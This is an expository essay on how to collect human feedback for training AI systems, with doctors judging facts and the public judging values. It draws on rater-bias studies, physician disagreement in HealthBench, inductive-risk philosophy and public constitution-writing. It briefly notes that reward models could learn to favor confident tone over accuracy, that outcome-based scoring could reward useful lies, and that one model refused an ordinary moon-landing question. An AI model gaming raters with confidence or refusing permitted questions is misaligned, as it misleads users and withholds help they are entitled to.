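Division by dimension, in which doctors score accuracy and the public scores acceptability, depends on people being able to judge one quality separately from the others. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that seems to offer a test of this. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored chatbot replies from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with at least three people scoring each reply. Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943, compared with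 0.853 in the earlier HelpSteer dataset. A correlation of 1 would mean that either score predicts the other exactly.

Wang and colleagues think the rise reflects better models. Nearly every reply was now coherent, so accuracy mattered more. On this reading, the raters used the scales properly and found that a reply's helpfulness depends mostly on its accuracy. But the raters may instead have formed one impression of each reply and recorded it twice, which psychologists call a halo effect.

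The other scores don't settle the matter. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and only 0.06 with verbosity, so no single impression affected every score equally. But coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4 and varied too little to follow helpfulness closely. Verbosity is neither clearly good nor clearly bad, so a rater who loved a reply had no particular reason to raise or lower that score.

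The rise from 0.853 is also hard to interpret. Scores for both qualities were more spread out in the second dataset, which tends to raise a correlation by itself. The prompts had changed from business tasks with attached documents to mostly everyday requests. About half of all the ratings were left out of the final dataset, partly because the vendor removed raters who often disagreed with the others.

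The two labels may simply overlap. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a successor dataset, counts words in raters' reasons for their choices. Its list for correctness includes "complete", "missing" and "informative" as well as "accurate" and "false". A reply that omits half of what the user needed is, almost by definition, also unhelpful. Words from this list appeared in 49.4 percent of the reasons, against 16.5 percent for words such as "helpful" and "useful". This supports Wang and colleagues a little, though a rater who already dislikes a reply can easily call it "inaccurate".

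Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had already devised a more direct test in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They asked crowdworkers to mark replies for ten kinds of error, and included some replies that the same model had written to a different prompt. These replies were irrelevant but no less factual, and the researchers told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The raters still marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. They didn't mark them down for repetition, refusal or formatting, which are easier to check.

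This is good evidence that an overall impression affects accuracy ratings, at least when checking takes effort. Hosking and colleagues also had separate groups give the overall scores and mark the errors, so no rater could carry an impression from one task to the other. With the groups separated, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did. The tasks and models differed from those in HelpSteer2, so this doesn't show how much of the 0.943 was halo, but some of it probably was.

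Models that act as raters have the same problem. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade student essays and measured halo, defined as the correlation between sub-scores beyond what the essay's true quality explains. Requesting each sub-score separately cut halo roughly in half. Trained human graders showed halo too, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models were worse. A developer could similarly have doctors score accuracy and another group score tone, but the doctors would still see the tone, which could affect their accuracy scores.

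People can separate some qualities when they rate replies. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports a case in which seven people compared two replies. All seven found the same reply more hedged and the other more direct, yet they split 2–5 on which was better overall. Since they agreed on how to describe the replies, their disagreement was about how much to value caution and directness. This is only one case, and anyone can see hedging on the page, but a rater can't tell from the page whether a drug dose is right.

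High agreement among raters doesn't show that they measured the intended quality. For HelpSteer2, agreement on correctness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 (1 would be perfect) as Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines and removed ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. An AI judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined scores were reliable, so they weren't guessing. They were apparently measuring something different from the experts, whose scores predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the AI judge's did.

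### Confident replies and useless citations

To find out what else affects accuracy ratings, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. They then checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive replies. They also thought cautious replies contained more errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers were testing their own hypothesis and may have been biased, but it is hard to see how bias would have produced this reversal, which surprised them.

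If Reply B calmly names a strained muscle as the most likely cause, a lay rater may therefore score it as more accurate than a reply that lists three possibilities and admits uncertainty. Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that tone caused the higher ratings, because good replies may also sound more assertive. The experiment on errors is better evidence that tone affects ratings. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to favor confidence over accuracy.

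Citations raise a similar worry. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed users' votes on chatbots that search the web and found that irrelevant citations raised a reply's appeal almost as much as citations that supported its claims (estimated effects of 0.27 and 0.29). But in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people comparing answers to research questions preferred fewer citations from a wider range of sources, and penalized replies whose citations didn't match the reference list.

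These results may differ because checking was easier in some tasks than in others. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let people follow the steps behind a chatbot's claims about data. The citations made correct statements seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. *Trust Me on This* (2026) found that people rated the more reliable of two answers as more trustworthy in 84 of 300 cases, and in 165 of 300 after they saw explanations. Specific examples also made answers seem more trustworthy whether or not they were true.

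Laypeople's accuracy ratings therefore have some value, but how much depends heavily on what the rater can check. In the qualitative study *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators sometimes gave replies with mediocre sources good marks for credibility. The researchers suggest that the evaluators may have trusted the chatbot blindly or only skimmed its sources. In the sore chest example, few raters could check the claim about strained muscles, even with a medical journal to consult.

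### Politics and the line between fact and opinion

Political loyalty is one way raters' wants could affect their factual judgments. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that crowdworkers' own party made no detectable difference to their errors when they rated the truthfulness of politicians' statements. They also didn't favor statements from politicians on their own side. But they overrated statements from the Australian Labor Party, even though they may have been unfamiliar with the parties concerned. Names can mislead AI raters too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that a sentence saying that Elon Musk or the investor Peter Thiel backed a business model shifted an AI model's ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points.

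Partisanship shows up more clearly when people have to decide whether a statement is one of fact or opinion. *Fact-opinion differentiation* reports a 2019 survey in which Americans sorted 12 statements this way. A statement counted as factual if evidence could prove or disprove it. Respondents averaged 59.9 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and 45.7 percent of them did no better than chance. Only 26 percent recognized "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old" as a (false) statement of fact. The researchers suspect that many people thought the claim was wrong but believed others were entitled to their opinion.

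People who knew more about politics made fewer random mistakes, but no fewer partisan ones. The more strongly respondents preferred one party to the other, the more they classified statements that favored their own side as facts and statements that favored the other side as opinions. The test counted as factual the statement that the Islamic State had lost "a significant portion" of its territory in Iraq and Syria in 2017, but the researchers later conceded that this was borderline, because "significant" is partly a judgment. The group had lost 95 percent of its territory by the end of that year, so few people would dispute the word.

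Some of the partisan answers may not have been sincere. Graham and Yair, in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, compare the situation to a restaurant with excellent food and terrible service. A customer asked only about the food may rate it lower because of the service, but is less likely to do so after a chance to complain about the service. In four surveys with 10,614 respondents in the United States and Israel, Graham and Yair asked some people whether they agreed with a statement or thought it was accurate before asking whether it was fact or opinion. This narrowed the gap between political opponents in all four surveys, clearly in three. They estimate that insincere answers had inflated the gaps by 50 to 60 percent in the United States and about 30 percent in Israel.

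Accuracy didn't improve, though, because the extra question removed two kinds of answer. Some people had knowingly given a wrong answer to make a political point, and others had made a political point and happened to be right. A developer might still borrow the idea and ask raters which reply they like before asking which is more accurate. That could reduce the halo effect, but it wouldn't give raters medical knowledge they lack.

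### Truthfulness data with a political lean

A developer might try to avoid these difficulties by leaving laypeople out of the factual half and training a reward model only on statements that are plainly true or false. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* considered a similar division in 2019, in which data such as books and web pages would ideally supply only information about the world, and human judgments would supply the values. But it warned that developers can't cleanly separate facts from values when they build models. Even a simple rule that mentions gender relies on a program that can recognize gender, and several commercial programs misclassified 1 percent of white men but up to 34 percent of Black women.

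Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements. One set came from Wikipedia, one covered science, one contained questions designed to tempt models into falsehoods, and one listed obvious facts. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap was usually wider for larger models.

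The lean varied by topic. Left-leaning statements scored higher on climate, energy and especially labor unions, while right-leaning ones scored higher on taxes and the death penalty. Some of this could reflect facts, since a model that rewards truth should score a statement that accepts that people are warming the climate higher than one that denies it. That explanation works less well for labor unions, where most political claims combine facts and values or are purely value judgments.

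Fulay and colleagues looked for political content in the training data and found it in about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others. The lean remained after they removed it. They also tested whether the lean could come from wording that true and left-leaning statements share, such as using "not" less often. A simple model that learned only from short runs of words leaned the same way on the list of obvious facts, so wording may explain that result, but it didn't explain the other three results. One weakness of the test is that another language model wrote all the political statements and may have made one side's more appealing.

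The lean could also have been there before Fulay and colleagues trained their models on true and false statements. The models had already been trained on a great deal of other text, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) attributes value biases in reward models to that earlier training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that models' political positions closely follow those in their training data, but left the connection with factual accuracy to future work.

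Later studies of chatbots' politics are consistent with parts of the 2024 finding but don't explain it. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, compared models' answers to a German voting guide with the parties' positions and also found that larger models leaned further left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies that found a left-leaning tendency and some in which the direction depended on the topic. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) analyzed 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that measures of political bias often shift with the wording of the prompt, although models trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left than those without that training.

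A developer therefore can't keep values out of a reward model just by keeping them out of the questions. Even if doctors and historians supplied every factual verdict, the developer would still have to test the finished model on matched political statements to find out what else it had learned to reward. This doesn't mean that the facts were biased or that experts should adjust them to produce a neutral model.

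## The experts' part: factual verdicts and the values inside them

Doctors already judge chatbots' medical answers on a large scale. The best-known example is HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in 2025 that is built on 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on it. They wrote criteria for what a good reply should contain or avoid, each worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, then checks replies against the criteria, so the doctors do most of their judging in advance and the test can score any number of replies.

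*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries that Google Search gives for medical questions. GPT-4.1 did the grading because there were 41,180 criteria to check and the study's own coders had no clinical training. On a sample of 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more (0.707, where 1 is perfect agreement) than they agreed with one another (0.681). GPT-4.1 therefore looks like a good substitute for a physician as a grader, but the scores also show that physicians often disagree.

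### How often doctors agree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 verdicts in which 186 physicians decided whether a reply met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case. They disagreed in 22.5 percent of all cases and in 25.8 percent of those about referring people to emergency care. If the reply to the user with the sore chest is typical, there is about a one in four chance that two physicians would disagree about whether it handled the referral properly.

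Most of the variation in the physicians' verdicts depended on the particular case. The criterion they were applying explained 15.8 percent, and which physician was judging explained only 2.4 percent, so differences in strictness between doctors aren't the main reason they disagreed. No medical specialty stood out as having especially high disagreement.

Missing information mattered more. Physicians had separately labeled what was uncertain in a subset of the conversations. Doctors split on 28.0 percent of the cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left something out, compared with 13.4 percent where medicine has no clear answer and 13.2 percent where nothing was uncertain. The user with the sore chest hasn't mentioned their age or whether they have ever had a clot, so each doctor has to assume these details. A developer could reduce disagreement by giving raters fuller cases, but not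 by much, because the labels explained only about 3 percent of its variation.

Borgohain and Mariathas also had three language models sort the criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. By majority vote, the models classed 70.3 percent as normative. They agreed only moderately, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that HealthBench's doctors spent much of their time on questions that the division proposal would at least partly give to the public. Criteria that were more normative produced only very slightly more disagreement, so removing value-laden words from the form would probably not make doctors agree much more often.

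OpenAI used clinicians more directly when it changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the work of more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal replies and others rated the model's. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. Two clinicians who each approved half the replies at random would agree half the time, so this is better than chance but far from unanimous.

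Calling a reply "desirable" is a judgment about values as well as clinical facts. One of OpenAI's three topics was emotional reliance, where users may become attached to the chatbot at the expense of other people. A psychologist can predict better than most people whether a reply will leave a lonely user more isolated. But psychologists have no special authority on how far a company should discourage an adult from preferring to spend time with a chatbot. OpenAI wrote the definitions of good and bad behavior and had outside experts review them.

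*ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, compared two groups of physicians who graded replies to the same 250 cases. One group had 90 members, mostly residents, and the other had 45, nearly all more senior. Agreement was substantial but uneven. The difficult replies were often broadly plausible but didn't state when the patient should seek emergency care or what would change the diagnosis. A reply that told the user with the sore chest to "see a doctor if it gets worse" would probably also divide doctors.

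More specific criteria may help. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that automated graders agreed much more often on criteria written for one question than on generic ones shared between questions. A grader can easily check whether a reply mentions coughing up blood, but has to interpret "refers appropriately". But a specific criterion catches only the errors its author thought of.

### What experts can't put into words

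If the public sets objectives and experts write rules to serve them, the experts also have to state what they look for. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. Nine experts from language research and the IT industry scored AI-generated business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. They then described their backgrounds, stated their criteria for each quality and explained their scores for a few examples. The researchers edited a small language model to imitate each expert and counted how often its score exactly matched the expert's.

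Adding an expert's stated criteria to their background made the imitation worse for seven of the nine, by up to 13 percentage points, and better for only one. When the explanations were added too, the imitation was still worse for seven of the nine than with the background alone. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also point out that the experts stated their criteria after scoring, so some may have been rationalizing.

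The method may also partly explain the result. The researchers used a technique designed for changing facts stored in a model, and a larger model that read the criteria might have done better. The study also concerned business proposals, which are very different from medical questions about chest pain. Still, the result is a reason to check whether rules match the judgment of the people who wrote them. A doctor who writes "advise emergency care for chest soreness with breathlessness" should see a few dozen replies that follow the rule and say which ones are wrong.

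When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5 percent of their scores were unchanged, and the rest had moved by one point. The reported percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so this is only weak evidence that the experts were inconsistent. The imitations matched 36 percent of scores for technical validity but only 4 percent for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues think this is because a reader can judge technical validity mostly from the proposal, while innovativeness takes outside knowledge or value judgments. That is plausible, but the imitations matched 34 percent of scores for market size, which also seems to take outside knowledge.

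### How sure is sure enough

Even a doctor with clear criteria has to make a value judgment if the form offers only "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose the claim is "This user does not have an emergency", and the doctor thinks it is 95 percent likely to be true. Medical training doesn't determine whether 95 percent is enough to mark the claim correct. That depends on how serious each possible error would be, which is a value question. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

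Let p be the probability that the claim is true, C1 the cost of accepting it if it is false, and C2 the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C1. Rejecting it is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pC2. Accepting is better when (1 − p)C1 is less than pC2, which rearranges to:

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

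The threshold depends only on how the two costs compare:

| How bad false acceptance is, compared with false rejection | Threshold | Claim with p = 0.80 | Claim with p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.50 | Accept | Accept |
| 5 times worse | 0.83 | Reject | Accept |
| 9 times worse | 0.90 | Reject | Accept |
| 30 times worse | 0.97 | Reject | Reject |

Two of the raters in the earlier example put the chance of an emergency at 5 percent, but one thought a missed emergency was 5 times as bad as a needless visit and the other thought it was 30 times as bad. On this form, the first would mark the claim correct and the second would mark it incorrect, which would look to the developer like a disagreement about medicine.

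The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid making value judgments as part of their job, which includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be, Rudner argued, depends on how bad a mistake would be, "in the typically ethical sense".

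Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gives the example of a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of ball bearings for roller skates. Tests on a sample from each might make it equally probable that each whole batch is good. A manufacturer could still reasonably accept the bearings and reject the vaccine, because a mistake about the vaccine would be much worse.

Inductive risk is a separate problem from mixed claims such as "this advice is harmful". Even with a perfect definition of "emergency", doctors would still have to decide how likely an emergency must be before they call a case one. Inductive risk may also explain some of the disagreement among physicians in HealthBench, which lists risk tolerance and perceived severity among the reasons they differ.

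### Reporting the probability instead

Richard Jeffrey agreed with Rudner's reasoning but disputed the assumption that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses. The same batch of vaccine might be for children or for pet monkeys, and someone could be confident enough in it to inoculate a monkey but not a child, so no single verdict on the batch suits both the physician and the veterinarian. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for every less demanding use. Jeffrey thought the scientist should instead report one probability and let the physician and the veterinarian each decide what to do.

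Applying the division proposal here would change the rating form. The doctor would estimate how likely it is that the user has an emergency, for example 5 percent, instead of choosing "correct" or "incorrect". A panel from the public would separately decide how many needless visits are acceptable to catch one emergency. The developer would then calculate the threshold and train the chatbot to follow it.

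Keeping the two answers apart has several advantages. If the panel changes its mind after seeing the results, the developer can recalculate without asking the doctors again. The developer can also use the same 5 percent figure with a different threshold for a second chatbot, perhaps one that advises nurses who will examine the patient anyway. Disagreements are also easier to interpret, because if one doctor writes 5 percent and another writes 30, they clearly disagree about the facts.

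The form would take longer to fill in, because a reply may contain twenty claims, though most of them don't need a probability. Jeffrey conceded that his account doesn't resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are. Doctors could likewise tick the claims that nobody seriously doubts and give probabilities only for the few on which the advice depends.

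Another reply would keep the old form. The overview *Inductive Risk* mentions the philosopher Isaac Levi, who distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. Under that distinction, a doctor could mark a claim correct by the usual standards of medical research and leave others to decide what to do about it. This works better for a journal article than for a rating, because the developer trains the chatbot on the doctor's rating. For the people who later get the chatbot's advice, accepting the claim is nearly the same as acting on it.

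### Values behind the number

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others, but he counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest difficulties for his own view.

Philosophers still disagree about how serious the problem is. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, argues that an ideal scientist who reasons by the rules of probability needn't make the kind of value judgments that undermine value-free science. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, also defends Jeffrey, drawing on theories of rational belief. Neither defense helps much with a real doctor, who at some point has to stop looking for evidence and write down a number.

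That choice matters more when the number is close to the public's threshold. If a missed emergency is 30 times as bad as a needless visit, the chatbot should send users to hospital whenever the chance of an emergency is above about 3 percent. If it is 5 times as bad, the cutoff is about 17 percent. When the evidence supports any figure from 4 to 7 percent, the doctor's choice within that range doesn't change the advice under either cutoff. But if the evidence supports anything from 2 to 8 percent and the public has chosen the 3 percent cutoff, a nervous doctor can get users sent to hospital by writing 4 instead of 2.

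The philosopher Heather Douglas thinks values enter even earlier, when scientists decide what to record as data. Her main example, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, is a 1978 study that gave rats different doses of dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumors. Over the next fourteen years, three groups reexamined the slides and reached different conclusions about how much cancer there was. Counting doubtful tissue as healthy makes dioxin look safer and may lead to weak regulation, while counting it as cancerous may lead to needlessly expensive regulation. An industry-sponsored reexamination found less cancer and helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

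The doctors' 5 percent would depend on similar decisions. Someone has to decide from old hospital records which patients had an emergency, and perhaps whether a tiny clot that might never have caused trouble counts as one. Douglas argues that researchers often can't estimate the uncertainty in each such decision and carry it through to the final figure, even if they could in principle. For example, studies of causes of death rely on death certificates, which are especially unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rates well. Even where researchers can make an estimate, they still have to judge whether it is reliable enough, so Rudner's objection still applies.

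Douglas argues that values can help determine how much evidence a claim needs but can never take the place of evidence. In *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, she compares an expert to someone deciding whether to shout "Fire!" in a building. A false alarm may get people hurt in the rush, but waiting for certainty is dangerous too. Someone whose word others will act on has a duty to consider both errors.

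She also considers leaving the value judgments to somebody else, which is close to what the division proposal recommends. She objects that these overseers would have to follow the research at every stage and have the power to change it, and that scientists would resent them and think less about consequences themselves. Often only the scientists can see what might go wrong. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists realized that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Hans Bethe worked out that this was extremely unlikely.

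A defender of the division proposal can answer that the public can give experts general instructions in advance instead of supervising them. For example, it could tell them to count doubtful cases as emergencies, or to report the figure both with and without those cases. The experts would still have to make the choices nobody foresaw, but they could record them for others to challenge. This seems a good answer for chest pain, where many people have studied the same kind of patient, but a weaker one for new research.

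Careful wording is another way to keep values out. Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) argued that scientists can avoid value-laden decisions by stating their uncertainties openly, and used the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an example. An exact probability isn't always necessary. Doctors unwilling to commit to 5 percent could say that the chance of an emergency is almost certainly between 1 and 20 percent.

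This range includes both the 3 percent and 17 percent cutoffs, so the statement is safe but doesn't help anyone choose a reply. A narrower range would be more useful but also more likely to be wrong. Deciding how narrow to make it means weighing usefulness against the risk of error, which again requires a value judgment. Hedging does at least let the public see how much the doctors don't know.

### Whether experts' politics affect their findings

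These arguments show that values could affect experts' findings, but not how often they do. The groups' different readings of the dioxin slides suggest that values had an effect, but the groups may have disagreed for purely scientific reasons.

The economist George Borjas and the sociologist Nate Breznau tested this more directly. Seventy-one research teams had used the same data to study whether immigration affects public support for social welfare programs, and their members had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. Teams that favored immigration tended to report more positive effects than teams that opposed it. These opinions were not randomly assigned, so some other difference between the teams may explain part of the gap. But the teams could analyze the data in many ways, and Douglas's argument suggests that values would matter most where researchers have that much choice.

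A doctor estimating the risk of a clot usually has less political interest in the answer than a social scientist studying immigration. The small differences between individual physicians in HealthBench are also somewhat reassuring, because they suggest that few doctors were much stricter or more lenient than their colleagues. But a value that nearly all doctors share, such as a strong dislike of missing a diagnosis, wouldn't show up as a difference between them. To detect it, a developer would have to compare the doctors' estimates with patients' outcomes, or include experts with different habits, such as epidemiologists who don't treat anyone.

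### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

Experts are used to judge facts because they are right more often than other people, but in some fields models are now right more often than the experts who test them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, each typically a day's work or less for a world expert. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. It had at first seemed to miss several more, but when the researchers consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's. A developer who had trained a model on the original verdicts would have penalized it for correct answers.

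Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors by AI models on six widely used physics tests. In 194 cases the question or the official answer was defective, and in 95 the grading was wrong. Only 19 were real mistakes by a model. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is equivalent.

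These figures don't mean that most official answers are wrong, because for four of the six tests the physicists reviewed only questions on which one model had apparently failed every time. This also means that nobody would have noticed a mistake that the model and the official answer shared.

Experts were still essential in both studies, but instead of giving the first verdict, they now investigated disagreements and worked out who was right. Deferring to the model would have been a mistake, since Astra wrongly declared two of the problems impossible when it had no web access. Chandra and colleagues also think physicists remain better at choosing which problems are worth solving, though that is partly a question of values.

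Such investigations are easier in physics than in medicine. A physicist can redo a calculation, but a cardiologist who disagrees with a model about a patient's chest pain may have only their experience to counter a fluent argument, and might defer to the model when they shouldn't. One precaution is to have a second cardiologist assess both answers without knowing which came from the model, and to find out what happened to the patient where possible.

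If models become more reliable than doctors at estimating risks, the argument for giving doctors the factual half of the work would support giving most of that half to models, but it would not support giving them any of the public's half.

### Scoring accuracy without raters

A developer can also try to assess a model's factual accuracy without raters, by scoring the model against events. Kazeev and Phan (2026) recommend this in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, because raters tend to reward answers that feel right to them. They would use calibration tests and forecasting scores instead.

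A model is well calibrated if, of all the things it calls 5 percent likely, about 5 percent happen. This isn't enough by itself. If 5 percent of users with sore chests have an emergency, a model that answers "5 percent" for every one of them is perfectly calibrated and can't tell any of them apart. Forecasting scores also reward a model for distinguishing between cases. A common one, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. When the true chance is 5 percent, a model that forecasts q gets an average score of:

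0.05(1 − q)² + 0.95q²

This is lowest when q is 5 percent, so the model does best on average by giving the true probability. The model doesn't need a rater to like its answer, and nobody has to choose a threshold for calling it correct.

But values affect even this score. A forecast of 5 percent, the true probability, has an average score of 0.0475 (lower is better), and a forecast of 30 percent has 0.11. A forecast of zero would mean telling every user that they are certainly fine, yet it has an average score of 0.05, only slightly worse than the true probability. Another common choice, the logarithmic score, is also best on average when the forecast is the true probability, but it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero as soon as one user has an emergency. Choosing between these scores means deciding how bad it is to be confidently wrong about a rare disaster, and the public could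 reasonably have a say in that.

Kazeev and Phan would also judge advice by its results, scoring a business plan by whether the business survives and a clinical recommendation by how patients do. They accept that someone has to choose which result counts, because educational advice, for example, might raise a student's earnings but reduce their independence. Where people disagree about the goal, Kazeev and Phan treat the choice as a legitimate value trade-off. They also warn that scoring by results alone would reward useful lies, since patients may stick to a treatment better if a chatbot exaggerates how well it works. They would therefore make honesty a requirement that no good outcome can outweigh.

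Scoring answers against events still requires experts, because somebody has to establish what happened. A doctor has to decide whether the user had a clot, and a user who stayed home and recovered may never get a diagnosis. No one can observe what would have happened if the same user had received the other reply. Many factual claims in a chatbot's answers, such as why a muscle hurts, don't predict anything a developer could easily check.

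Where outcomes are available, though, a developer can score the doctors the same way as the model. Comparing a few hundred probabilities from each doctor with what happened to the patients would show which doctors deserve more weight and whether any still do better than the model.

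## The public's part: finding out what people value

Hospital records can show whether a doctor is right that 5 percent of users with sore chests have an emergency, but not whether a citizen is right that one missed emergency is as bad as 30 needless visits. A developer who wants the public's values therefore can't mark the answers right or wrong, and has to check who answered, what they knew at the time, and whether they would say the same thing a week later.

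### Ratings from a more varied group

The smallest change to ordinary RLHF is to keep the rating form and recruit different raters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, aiming for a balance of gender, age, ethnicity and politics. Each person scored five chatbot replies to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

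People who rated the same reply disagreed roughly 85 percent of the time, and some of the disagreement was linked to gender, race and political views. With the raters' other traits held constant, men rated replies 18 percent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did.

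Ali and colleagues then trained seven small and medium-sized models on one group's ratings at a time. Training on women's ratings produced less toxic replies than training on men's, by 0.035 on the researchers' measure. Replies were somewhat more emotionally aware after training on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives, and from White rather than Black participants.

How the researchers processed the ratings made a bigger difference. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while training on the majority's verdict reduced it by only 0.158. Using only replies on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039, though this probably left much less data to train on. A five-point scale worked better than a yes-or-no rating, and one training algorithm reduced toxicity about eight times as much as another. A developer could therefore recruit a perfectly representative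 sample of people and still lose much of what they said through a technical choice it never asked the public about.

These results, however, depend on GPT-4o-mini's scores of the finished models. Those scores agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, but the participants disagreed about what is toxic. A rater who thought the original replies were fine might not consider a lower toxicity score an improvement.

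*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) mentions two larger collections of ratings: PRISM, with 1,500 English speakers, and a dataset in progress with around 15,000 people in five countries. It objects that participants in such projects provide input but have no power over the final model.

### Voting on principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public for principles instead of ratings. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers chose participants to match the US population in age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people who weren't familiar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

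Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They started with 21 examples from the researchers and could add their own after voting on 30 statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they thought a written principle couldn't achieve, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

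To choose among them, software divided the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the other group that agreed:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

A statement with support from 95 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other scores 0.285. One with 90 and 80 percent support scores 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The researchers chose that cutoff because it gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles.

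*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is a kind of majority rule over users who disagree. The scoring method partly answers the objection, since a statement scores poorly if either group rejects it. But it protects only the two groups that the software happened to find. A small minority scattered across both would have little effect on the score.

The method also favors statements that hardly anyone would oppose. Two of the researchers' examples took opposite sides on whether the common good should come before individual liberty, and neither became a principle. Under the final list, the chatbot should both avoid harm and respect human autonomy, but the list does not rank them. Avoiding harm may favor sending the user with the sore chest to the emergency department, while respecting autonomy may favor explaining the odds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs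 to the model.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and one by Anthropic. The two performed about equally well in language and math, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it wasn't, while the other refused to answer. But the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles.

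Participants were told that their rules would directly instruct the researchers' chatbot. The rules did so, but the chatbot was an experimental model. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial model, Claude.

### Asking about a company's rules

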